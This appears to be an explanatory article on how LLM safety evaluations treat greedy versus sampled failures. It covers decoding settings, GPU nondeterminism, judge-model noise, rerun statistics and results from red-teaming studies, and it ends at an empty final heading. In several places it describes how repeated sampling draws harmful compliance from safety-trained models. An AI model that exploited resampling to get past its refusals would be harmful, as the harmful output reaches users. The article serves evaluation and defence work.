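# Deterministic and sampled failures in language model safety evaluations

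## What are deterministic and sampled failures?

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and a separate rule then picks one. A safety evaluation sends the model requests it ought to refuse, such as a request for a scam email, and counts a harmful answer as a failure. Because the picking rule may involve chance, a model can fail the same request in two ways. In a *greedy failure*, loosely called a deterministic failure, the model gives a harmful answer when the rule always picks the most probable piece. In a *sampled-only failure*, the model answers safely under that rule but gives a harmful answer in some random draws.

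Most tests cannot distinguish deterministic from sampled failures because they use only one answer per prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) describes this as the usual practice with the standard collections of harmful requests. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the same practice across language model evaluation generally and attributes it to the cost of generating and grading more answers.

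### How a model produces an answer

Models work in tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands. For each token in the vocabulary the network computes a score, the logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: it exponentiates each one and divides by the total. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is therefore a product of one factor per token:

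$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, illustrates the picking step with a line of length 1 cut into pieces, one per token, each as long as that token's probability. *Sampling* is like throwing a dart at a random point on the line and taking the token whose piece it hits. *Greedy decoding* always takes the token with the longest piece.

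*Temperature* adjusts the probabilities before a token is sampled. It divides every logit by a number *T*, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling so that the total is 1 again. When *T* is below 1, likely tokens gain probability at the expense of unlikely ones, and when it is above 1, the probabilities become more equal. As *T* approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. At exactly 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software uses greedy decoding instead, though real hardware does not always give identical results even then.

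*Top-p sampling* keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold such as 0.95, rescales those probabilities to sum to 1, and samples from the set. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced the method as nucleus sampling, after finding that unrestricted sampling produced poor text and that likelihood-maximising methods produced text more predictable than human writing. By Aboulalaâ's figures, if implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, an unrestricted sample of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one. A related setting, top-k, keeps a fixed number of tokens. These restrictions matter for safety testing because top-p can make a harmful answer that begins with a rare token impossible, while temperature alone never reduces any token's probability to zero.

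A computer generates random numbers with a calculation that starts from a chosen value, called the *seed*, and the same seed gives the same numbers. Fixing the seed therefore fixes the random draws without changing the model's probabilities. This makes an answer reproducible, but not necessarily representative. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, adds that fixing the seed is brittle because it works only on the exact same model. Users of a hosted model can't fully rely on it either. OpenAI provides a seed setting but promises only "mostly consistent" outputs, according to Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) in *Stochastic CHAOS*.

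Safety researchers do not agree on which sampling settings to use. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026), a test of 14 models on multiple-choice versions of harmful requests, set the temperature to 0 wherever the provider allowed it. *Token Buncher* (2025), a paper on protecting models from harmful retraining, measured harmfulness at temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95 and top-k 50, and described this as the most common configuration. Failure rates measured under these two protocols are different quantities.

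### How an answer becomes a failure

Each answer is labeled by a *judge*, which may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model with written instructions. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a judge model that scores each answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. If they had set the threshold at 0.5, every answer with that score would also have counted as a failure, with no change in the model under test.

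Judges also disagree with each other. Larsen gave two judge models the same rubric for sorting answers into refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. They agreed on 89.1% of the answers that both labelled, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance) of 0.62. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, the label changed across seeds and temperatures on 32% of prompts under one judge and 27.3% under the other. To handle such disagreements, *When Choices Become Risks* ran three wordings of the judge's instructions on every answer and had three of its authors settle the conflicting labels.

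Phrase lists are much cruder. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) drew 100 answers to each of 50 requests and found that a keyword judge scored every request as a success for the attacker. A request counted as a success if at least one answer lacked a listed refusal phrase, even if that answer was incoherent. Repeated sampling makes any such weakness worse. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, independently each time, then 100 safe answers to one prompt have a 63% chance of including at least one false failure.

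With a judge in place, the central quantity of the subject has a simple definition. The *per-prompt failure probability*, p(x), is the chance that one output for the prompt *x*, under stated settings, is a failure. If h(x, y) is 1 when the judge labels the answer *y* a failure and 0 otherwise, then

$$p(x) = \sum_{y} P(y \mid x)\, h(x, y)$$

where P(y | x) already includes the effect of temperature and top-p. Angell and colleagues call the same quantity "query-risk". It belongs to a prompt, a model, a group of settings and a judge all together, so a bare statement that a prompt "fails 2% of the time" is incomplete.

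Nobody can compute the sum in full, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. One alternative is to add up only some of the terms. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which studies models that refuse too much, estimates a prompt's refusal probability by summing the probabilities of a fixed list of refusals. This misses any refusal not on the list. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, build a tree of possible continuations up to a fixed length, have a judge label the end of each branch, and calculate the probability of reaching a harmful one. They stress that a model can refuse in one draw and still have a substantial probability of producing a harmful continuation.

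The more common method is to draw many answers and divide the number of failures by the number of draws. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that its estimates were near zero with few draws and stabilized only after a moderate number. This happens because a few draws will usually miss a rare failure. If p(x) = 0.01, for example, five draws will all be safe 95% of the time.

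Setting aside numerical variation, p(x) can only be 0 or 1 under greedy decoding, while under sampling it can take any value from 0 to 1. A *repeatable failure* recurs in all or nearly all reruns under the stated settings, so its p(x) is at or near 1. The term applies to any decoding method, so a prompt that fails in 99 of 100 random draws is also a repeatable failure.

### Why the greedy answer can mislead

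Suppose a harmful prompt leaves a model with three possible first tokens. "Sorry" has probability 0.40 and always leads to a refusal. "Sure" has probability 0.35 and "Here" has 0.25, and both always lead to compliance. Greedy decoding always picks "Sorry", the most likely token, so a greedy test records a pass no matter how many times the tester repeats it. But at temperature 1, the model complies in 0.35 + 0.25 = 60% of draws. At temperature 0.5, each probability is squared before rescaling, which gives 0.16, 0.1225 and 0.0625. The model then complies in 0.185 / 0.345, or about 54%, of draws.

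The reverse can also happen. Suppose "Sure" has probability 0.40 and leads to compliance, while "Sorry" at 0.35 and "I" at 0.25 both lead to refusals. The greedy test then records a failure, even though the model refuses in most draws at temperature 1.

| Temperature | Compliance when "Sorry" leads | Compliance when "Sure" leads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 21% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 46% |
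| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 63% | 37% |

Greedy decoding compares single tokens, but the judge's label covers a group of answers. A group can hold most of the probability without containing the most probable token, just as two similar candidates can split a majority and both lose a plurality election. Even at temperature 0.1, about a fifth of the draws get a different label from the greedy answer.

Real refusals begin in very similar ways. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, gave 91 refusals to one set of harmful prompts under greedy decoding, and 87 of them began with "I'm sorry, but I". If compliant answers have more varied openings than refusals, greedy decoding will tend to favour refusal on close prompts. This is a conjecture, because the count covers only greedy refusals.

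The three-token example also puts all the randomness in the first word, which is too simple for models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) measured how much harmfulness scores varied between answers to the same prompt, with and without the reasoning text held fixed. Fixing the reasoning reduced the average standard deviation from 0.212 to 0.108 in one model and from 0.045 to 0.003 in another. So much of the randomness in these models' answers comes from which chain of reasoning is sampled.

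Individual prompts can split very sharply. Song and colleagues give the case of a school arithmetic question on which the greedy answer of Qwen2-7B was correct while 89% of 128 sampled answers were wrong. (The greedy answer reached the right number by muddled reasoning, treating a price of 6 dollars as 6 classes, so it looks more like luck than like knowledge which sampling spoiled.)

These mismatches need not cancel out over a whole test. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) describes a true-or-false test with one-token answers, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across questions. The average score is 2/3 under sampling but 3/4 at temperature 0, because greedy decoding rounds each question's probability to 0 or 1. If "correct" is taken to mean "refused", the same model's failure rate is 1/3 under sampling and 1/4 under greedy decoding. Miller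 therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores, unless the tester wants to study the model at the lower temperature.

The greedy answer is not necessarily the model's most likely answer. The most probable token at one step may lead to a point where every continuation is fairly improbable. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives a four-step example in which a sequence with probability 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.054 is more probable than the greedy one. Greedy decoding misses this sequence because its second token, with probability 0.3, is not the most probable one at that step.

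Finding the most probable whole answer would not help much either, because that answer can be untypical. Aboulalaâ compares generation to tossing a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The single most probable run of 100 tosses is all heads, yet it occurs only about once in 38,000 runs, and an ordinary run has around ten tails. In *MAP's not dead yet* (2023), Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel searched for the most probable complete answer of several models. For LLaMA-7B, an early open model without instruction training, that answer was empty on 70.7% of 1,000 prompts, and for Alpaca, a version trained to follow instructions, on 16%. They attribute this to open questions spreading their probability over a huge number of good answers, so that one degenerate answer can be more probable than any single good one and still rarely be drawn. In machine translation, *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020)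 found that the output of beam search, a method that searches for high-probability sentences, often did not appear among 1,000 random draws.

A greedy answer whose exact wording is rare among sampled answers is misleading about safety only if its label differs from that of the common answers. For example, a greedy refusal may appear word for word only once in a million draws, but it is still representative if nearly all the other draws are refusals with different wording. A single greedy answer isn't enough to tell whether the labels differ.

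### Two sources of chance

So far the prompt has been fixed, but in use prompts also vary at random, which adds a second source of chance that decoding settings do not affect. Wang calls the variation between answers to one question "prediction noise" and the variation from which questions are in the test "data noise". Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question, a different and equally good set of 100 questions could easily reverse their order, since the standard deviation of each score is about 5 questions.

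Miller separates the two sources with the law of total variance. For failures, take a random prompt and one draw, write 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and let p̄ be the average of p(x) over prompts. Then

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \mathrm{Var}_x[p(x)] + \mathbb{E}_x[p(x)(1-p(x))]$$

The variance of p(x) comes from the choice of prompt, and the average of p(x)(1 − p(x)) comes from sampling the model's response. Greedy decoding removes the sampling variance but can increase the variance between prompts. In another of Miller's examples, it triples the variance between questions.

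Two imaginary models illustrate the difference between deterministic and sampled failures. Both serve users who send one prompt each, picked at random from the same list of 1,000. Model A fails on one of those prompts every time and never on the other 999. Model B has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing each time it responds to any prompt. Both models produce one failure per 1,000 requests on average. Model A always fails when it receives its one bad prompt, but users still encounter the failure at random because the prompts are picked at random.

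A user who resends model A's bad prompt gets the harmful answer again, while a user of model B who retries will almost always get a safe one. A tester who runs the whole list once finds exactly one failure in model A, but finds none in model B about 37% of the time. If model B's greedy answers are all safe, a greedy test finds no failures in it. An evaluation report would list both one failing greedy answer and one failing draw in a thousand as "a failure", and it is far from obvious how an evaluator should count or weight each one.

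## Does a greedy failure recur every time?

When a prompt that got a harmful answer at temperature 0 is rerun, the text of the answer often changes, and occasionally the verdict changes with it. In principle neither should change, because greedy decoding involves no chance. In September 2025 Anthropic's reference manual for its Claude models warned that even at temperature 0.0 "the results will not be fully deterministic".

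### Why temperature 0 does not fix the output

The problem starts with rounding, which can make a computed total depend on the order of addition. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits. Suppose a machine keeps three. It computes 1230 + 4 = 1234 and rounds to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1230 + 8 rounds to 1240. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He, demonstrates this with eight numbers whose true sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 shuffled orders gave 102 different totals, all of them tiny.

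A language model computes its logits from very long sums, which graphics processors (GPUs) divide among many cores. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the popular explanation that the output varies because these cores finish in an unpredictable order. The programs that compute a model's output almost never add numbers in the order they arrive. When the lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, it got exactly the same result every time.

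The order of addition depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. With a large batch, each core can do whole sums for its own share of the requests. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits a single sum among several cores and combines the partial sums at the end, which changes how the numbers are grouped and therefore how they are rounded. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. The server as a whole is deterministic, since the same set of simultaneous requests would always get the same answers, but a user can't see or control the other requests.

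LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which describes a reproducible mode for the serving program SGLang, also names varying batch size as the largest cause. It takes this claim from the Thinking Machines post, so it isn't independent confirmation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that responses also change with the number and version of GPUs. A tester who controls the batch size may therefore still get a different greedy answer on another machine.

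Most of these rounding differences don't change the text, because the most probable token is usually much more probable than the next. They matter when two tokens are almost tied. Suppose "Sorry" and "Sure" both had a probability of almost exactly 0.375 as the first word of an answer. A change in the last digits could make either one the most probable. Since every later token depends on the earlier ones, the model could then refuse in one run and comply in another.

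Long answers are more likely to change between runs because they contain more near-ties between tokens. If each token had a one-in-1,000 chance of flipping, a 50-token refusal would come out unchanged 95% of the time, but a 1,000-token answer only 37% of the time. Consistent with this, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources* finds that the problem is especially strong in reasoning models, where a small early difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

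Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 distinct completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The model was Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model from Alibaba. It is easily confused with the much smaller Qwen3-8B, which the laboratory used for its speed test and which Willison (2025) names when he describes the accompanying code.

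### What it costs to make greedy output repeatable

To fix this, the laboratory made the calculation *batch-invariant*, so that each request's numbers are always added in the same order whatever else is in the batch. It replaced the kernels (small programs that run on the GPU) for the three operations that involve long sums: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention (the step in which the model combines information from earlier tokens). With the new kernels, all 1,000 Feynman completions were identical.

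Attention was the hardest of the three. Standard software divides a long sum into equal parts, with the number of parts depending on how busy the GPU is. A sum over 1,000 items might be split into four parts of 250, for example. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the parts instead, so the same sum is split into three parts of 256 and one of 232 regardless of load.

Giving up this flexibility makes the software slower. On one GPU, Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with the default software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel. The improved version took about 1.6 times as long as the default, though the laboratory attributes much of the slowdown to unoptimised code. For a safety test of a few thousand prompts, the extra time seems modest. But the method works only for testers who run the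 model themselves, and it doesn't guarantee the same output on different hardware.

Batch invariance also hides near-ties. If "Sorry" and "Sure" are practically tied, batch-invariant software will pick the same one every time, and the tester will record that the prompt always fails or never does. Users of an ordinary server could still get either answer. A test on batch-invariant software is reproducible, but 20 runs on an ordinary server may better reflect the real service.

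### Changed texts and changed verdicts

The split between "Queens, New York" and "New York City" changed the text without making the answer any more or less correct. A refusal can likewise change its wording without changing the safety verdict. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured both changes in wording and changes in verdict. They gave four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. Some requests were in plain text and others were disguised, for instance by swapping Latin letters for Cyrillic lookalikes. All decoding was greedy, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not.

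In one study, only 12–58% of responses were byte-for-byte identical when the same model was rerun on the same prompts, yet only 1.0–4.3% of the refusal verdicts flipped. Since at least 42% of the responses changed and at most 4.3% of the verdicts did, no more than about one in ten changed responses got a different verdict. Larsen found a similar flip rate for Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0, 5.1%, compared with 23.6% at temperature 1.0.

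The flips barely changed the overall rates, because about as many prompts switched from refusal to compliance as from compliance to refusal. Zhang and colleagues repeated nine conditions on versions of one model, Tülu 3, and the share of harmful requests refused changed by at most 2 percentage points. They caution that flips may not cancel out as closely in other tests.

Even if flips in opposite directions cancel exactly, a developer who wants a list of the failing prompts can get a different list from each run. The four models refused 91–99% of the harmful requests written in lookalike letters, so one to nine prompts per 100 failed. Suppose five of 100 prompts fail in the first run. In the second, the model refuses one of those five but fails on a prompt it had refused before. The failure rate is 5% both times and only 2% of all verdicts flipped, but 20% of the original failures did not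 recur.

The cause of these flips is less clear. Zhang and colleagues attribute them to batch composition (which prompts shared a batch), but they ran no experiment to isolate it. Their batch size was a constant 8 on a single GPU, so the fluctuating load of a shared server can't explain the flips. The judge may also have contributed. When they had it relabel unchanged responses in a separate check, the results agreed with the recorded verdicts to within 0–4 percentage points, about the size of the flips.

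### When the judge changes its verdict

A language model used as a judge, often called a grader, has the same numerical instability as the model under test. It can also run at the wrong temperature without anyone noticing. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined aisev, the open-source evaluation code of Japan's AI Safety Institute. The code called its grader without setting a temperature or a seed, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1.0. Across 20 identical runs, some borderline items flipped between pass and fail, with disagreement of up to about 50%.

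Tamba then made 690 calls across two providers, three model tiers and five sampling configurations to test whether better settings would stop the flips. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced them but didn't eliminate them. One or two of the seven items still changed under forced greedy decoding, with top-k set to 1 so that only the most probable token was available. All seven items were borderline, so this result doesn't estimate how often graders flip on ordinary answers, but it does show that greedy decoding can't make a grader's verdict on a close case reliable.

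A model does not always run at temperature 0 when an evaluator requests it. The software framework Agno used to treat an explicit 0 as "no value given" when calling Claude models, according to its changelog entry *Honor temperature 0 on Claude for deterministic output*. It dropped the setting, so the provider's default of about 1.0 applied. An evaluator could have set temperature 0 in the code and reported it in the published methods while the model was sampling at about 1.0.

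*Safer or Luckier?* (2025), which had judge models choose the safer of two answers, also found that votes changed at temperature 0. It suggests that these flips may occur because the judge scores the two answers as about equally safe, rather than because the grader is faulty. It recommends repeating the judgment and averaging the results.

*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a study of models that flatter their users, provides some evidence that averaging repeated scores works. Its judge scored 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The typical standard deviation of the five scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. But the average scores ranked the answers about equally well at all three temperatures, with a correlation of about 0.88 with the true levels. Without averaging, noise can change whether an answer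 near the pass mark passes or fails.

### Models with no temperature setting

Outside testers can't request greedy decoding from some recent models. Tamba reports that Anthropic withdrew the temperature setting with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Anthropic's guide for moving to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says both keep the restrictions on sampling settings that already applied to Claude Opus 5. LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to many providers' models, documents an error for any temperature other than the default on Claude Fable 5.1. This is consistent with Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, which describes the programming interface as matching that of Fable 5. The restriction probably remains in Claude Opus 5.5 too, because Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* doesn't mention temperature among the changes from Opus 5. The older Claude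 Sonnet 4.6 apparently still accepts the setting, since Anthropic's *Release notes* for November 2026 refer to requests that change it.

The restriction's effect depends on how a request reaches the model. A user's forum post, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, citing Anthropic's guide, reports that a non-default temperature produces an error on Opus 4.7. OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many models, instead ignores the setting for the same model. Its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that requests to Claude Sonnet 5 will succeed with the parameters "silently ignored". An error at least stops the test, but if the setting is ignored, the evaluator's log will show temperature 0 for answers the model produced under its default settings.

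Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 also reason before answering. Users cannot turn this off, but they can adjust how much the model reasons through an "effort" setting. The default is high on Opus 5 and medium on Opus 5.5, so an evaluator who compares those two models without setting the effort changes both the model and the effort level.

### Failing k times out of k

Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee that a failure will recur, and some models don't offer that setting, so "deterministic failure" has to be defined by what happens on reruns, not by the decoder settings. In practice, a failure is repeatable if the prompt fails in all *k* reruns.

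How much *k* of *k* proves depends on *k*. If the reruns are independent, a prompt with failure probability p(x) fails all of them with probability p(x)<sup>k</sup>. The 95% lower limit is the value of p(x) at which this probability equals 5%:

$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/k}$$

If all 20 reruns fail, the 95% lower confidence limit on the failure probability p(x) is 0.05<sup>1/20</sup>, or about 86%. If p(x) were lower, the chance of all 20 failing would be less than 5%.

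| Reruns, all failing | 95% lower limit on p(x) | Chance that a prompt with p(x) = 0.9 fails them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 90% |
| 5 | 55% | 59% |
| 10 | 74% | 35% |
| 20 | 86% | 12% |
| 59 | 95% | 0.2% |
| 299 | 99% | practically 0 |

By this calculation, a single greedy failure is very weak evidence of recurrence. But a rule that requires all *k* samples to fail becomes harder to satisfy as *k* grows, and a prompt that fails 90% of the time will usually not meet a 20-of-20 rule. Judge errors make the rule harder still to satisfy. If the judge misses 2% of harmful answers, independently each time, a prompt that always gets a harmful answer will score 20 of 20 only about 67% of the time. It therefore makes sense to have the judge label an answer more than once before one "safe" label disqualifies a prompt, or to accept 19 of 20, which still puts the lower limit at about 78%.

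The formula is also valid only if each rerun is an independent trial, which is doubtful at temperature 0. Twenty requests sent within a minute to a quiet server may all run at the same batch size and get the same rounding, and so produce the same result. With batch-invariant software, the reruns are exact copies, so 20 failures in 20 runs are no more evidence than one failure in one run. To find out whether a greedy failure will recur for users, an evaluator should spread the reruns over different times of day and, where possible, different machines.

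## What does greedy testing miss, and what does it overstate?

Rerunning a greedy failure can show that it recurs, but greedy reruns will almost never uncover a harmful answer that appears only under sampling. To look for such answers, Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained open models 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a standard collection of harmful requests, without jailbreaks (disguises or tricks meant to get past a model's refusals). Each model gave one greedy answer per request and 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1. A small language model trained to score harmfulness judged all the answers, about 3.1 million per model.

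| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | With at least one in 100 draws | With at least one in 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | not reported | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 11% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 17% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 5% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | not reported | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B failed on five of 313 requests in the greedy test, but 10,000 draws produced at least one harmful answer to nearly three quarters of the 313. Olmo-3-7B failed on one request in the greedy test. The 100-draw column covers only 100 of the requests.

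The models' ranking also depends on the number of draws. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie under greedy decoding. Qwen2.5-7B fails on more requests with 100 draws, but Llama-3.1-8B fails on more with 10,000, and Angell and colleagues report that the order changes after 1,000 draws. This is probably because more requests have a moderate chance of failure with Qwen2.5-7B, and more have a tiny chance with Llama-3.1-8B. If so, someone who retries a few dozen times would get harmful answers to more requests from Qwen2.5-7B, but someone who retries thousands of times would get more from Llama-3.1-8B.

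### One answer against ten thousand

The jump from 1.6% to 74.0% reflects changes in both the decoding method and the number of attempts, and the number of attempts could account for nearly all of it. Suppose every request had the same failure probability of 0.0135%. Then 10,000 draws per request would produce at least one harmful answer for 74% of the requests, but a single random draw for each of the 313 requests would produce only 0.04 harmful answers on average. The greedy test produced five. In this hypothetical case, the table would look much the same, but greedy decoding would overstate the average failure rate by a factor of more than 100.

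The greedy rate should be compared with the average share of harmful answers among the samples. Angell and colleagues don't report that average, but their counts set limits on it. If 74.0% of requests got at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples, the average for Llama-3.1-8B was at least 0.0074%. In the 100-sample run, 89 of the 100 requests got no harmful answer, so the average there was at most 11%. The greedy rate of 1.6% lies between these limits, so we can't tell whether greedy decoding understated or overstated how often this model answers these requests harmfully.

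The experiment is much better evidence about individual requests. A greedy pass might suggest that p(x) is practically zero. But the rise from 11% of requests at 100 draws to 74% at 10,000 suggests that for most requests p(x) lies somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. Neither a greedy answer nor a handful of samples can tell such a request apart from one that never fails. (Angell and colleagues go on to build an estimator that measures these small probabilities with far fewer draws.)

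### False positives in a very large sample

Judge errors, which already matter in 100 draws, matter far more in 10,000. If the judge wrongly flags a safe answer with probability *f*, independently each time, the chance that a perfectly safe request gets at least one false flag in *k* draws is

$$1-(1-f)^k$$

| False flags among safe answers | 100 draws | 1,000 draws | 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
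| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

A judge that is right about 99.99% of safe answers would therefore mark 63% of safe requests as failing, almost exactly the figure for Qwen2.5-7B. It would be hard to show that any judge is that accurate. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reworded the instructions of four judge models without changing their meaning. For three of them, the rewording changed 2.7% to 3.7% of the verdicts on clear-cut items. For the fourth, Gemini, it changed 6.5%, or 21.5% if unreadable replies count as changes. These rates are hundreds of times larger than an error rate of 1 in 10,000, though they are not false-positive rates, since the test altered the instructions and a verdict can change in either direction.

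Still, false positives probably don't explain the whole result. The same judge scored all five models, and it flagged at least one answer on only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. Even if all those flags were wrong, the false-positive rate on Olmo's answers would be only about 2 in 100,000. At that rate, false flags would account for 17.9% of requests for any model, far short of the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. This assumes that the judge errs equally often on all models, which may not be true. It could wrongly flag more answers from a model that often opens with "I can provide you with general information" before declining to give any than from one that refuses in a single sentence.

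Angell and colleagues print one answer of roughly this kind from Llama-3.1-8B, to a request about fake identity documents. The judge scored it 0.75, which is their threshold for harm. The answer gives general information, warns that forgery is illegal, and introduces a list of steps. The printed text ends at the number of the first step, though they may have shortened it. A person would need to see the rest to tell whether the answer was harmful.

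Such checks take little time because flagged answers are rare. Someone could read one flagged answer for each of Olmo-3-7B's 56 failing requests in an afternoon, though nobody could read 3.1 million answers.

### Twenty answers instead of ten thousand

Larsen used a more ordinary number of runs, 20 per request. Four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful requests from two other standard collections, 491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench. Each model answered every request with five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0), for a total of 70,080 answers. On average across the four models, the label changed at least once in the 20 runs for 24.9% of requests. The figure was 18.4% for Gemma 3 12B, the most stable model, and 27.7% for Qwen 3 8B.

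Many of these changes were between refusal and partial compliance rather than between safe and harmful answers. If partial compliance counts as refusal, the average falls from 24.9% to 11.4%. Requests for copyrighted text, about an eighth of the set, were by far the least stable. For 89.3% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm was that unstable. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, so the categories are rough, but they suggest that much of the instability occurs on requests whose harm is debatable.

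Judge noise adds to the count. Qwen 2.5 7B gave identical text in all five greedy runs for 154 requests, but the judge, at its default temperature of 1.0, labelled nine of them inconsistently. Across all temperatures, the judge gave different labels to 3.61% of pairs of identical Qwen 2.5 answers, compared with 0.44% for Llama 3.1 8B. If this noise affected every Qwen 2.5 answer equally, it would by itself change the label of about 31% of requests at least once in 20 runs. Larsen observed changes from all causes in only 26.3%, so the noise must be concentrated in a minority of borderline answers. If false positives are concentrated in the same way, the table above overstates how many safe requests they would affect at a given average rate.

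Larsen's counts also suggest that occasional failures were about seven times as common as repeatable ones. In 454 of the 3,504 pairs of a request and a model, at least one of the 20 answers fully complied. About 400 pairs (11.4% of the total) complied in some runs but not others, which leaves about 55 that complied in all 20, if both counts use the same judge's labels. Some of the 400 may also have complied under greedy decoding, so they aren't all sampled-only failures.

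The revised version of Larsen's paper recommends taking one sample under greedy decoding, three at low temperature, more at higher temperatures and ten when pooling temperatures, although its conclusion still gives a flat minimum of three. The advice is based on how often a small sample agrees with the majority label of the full set. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer agreed with the majority of five on 98.7% of requests at temperature 0 and on 90.3% at temperature 1.0. The 98.7% agreement shows only that greedy answers resemble other greedy answers, so it isn't evidence that one greedy answer finds the failures users would meet under sampling.

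Majority labels are also a poor target for a safety test because they hide failures that occur in a minority of runs. One request for copyrighted text got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full compliances, so its majority label is "partial". Another got 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 compliances, so its majority label is "refuse" even though 15% of the answers complied. At that rate, three draws would contain no compliance 61% of the time, and a tester who missed the failure could still match the majority label used as ground truth.

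Larsen estimates that an attacker who repeats a request would need a median of two attempts to get compliance. This estimate covers only the 454 pairs, each of which complied at least once in 20 runs, so it almost entirely excludes failures with a probability of 1 in 1,000.

### More runs at temperature 0

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) argues that testing each prompt only a few times makes models look safer than they are. Four models answered 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. A short test ran each prompt three times at temperature 0, and a long test ran it 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS 20B scored 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1 in the short test, but 19.5% and 7.8% of their answers failed in the long test at temperature 0.

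The number of runs can't explain this difference, because three runs and 100 runs at the same temperature have the same expected average. The longer test only measures it more precisely. The short test also used a different scale, giving half a point to answers that neither clearly refused nor gave outright harmful help. Applying that rule to the labels from the long test gives scores of about 0.88 and 0.92, still well below 0.978 and 0.989, so something else about the scoring or the runs must have differed.

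Broadwater finds that, for every model, more runs reveal more prompts that fail at least once. But the chance of finding at least one failure always rises with more runs, even if the average is no worse than the short test suggested. The more useful finding is that some failures appeared in only some runs, even at temperature 0.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, also by Broadwater, appears to report the same experiments, so it should not count as a second confirmation. It describes the same four models, sampling schedule and calibration results, although it mentions about 225 prompts instead of 90. It also gives an average failure rate of 14.4% for the short test, which is too high to make the models look safe.

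### How closely greedy results track the average

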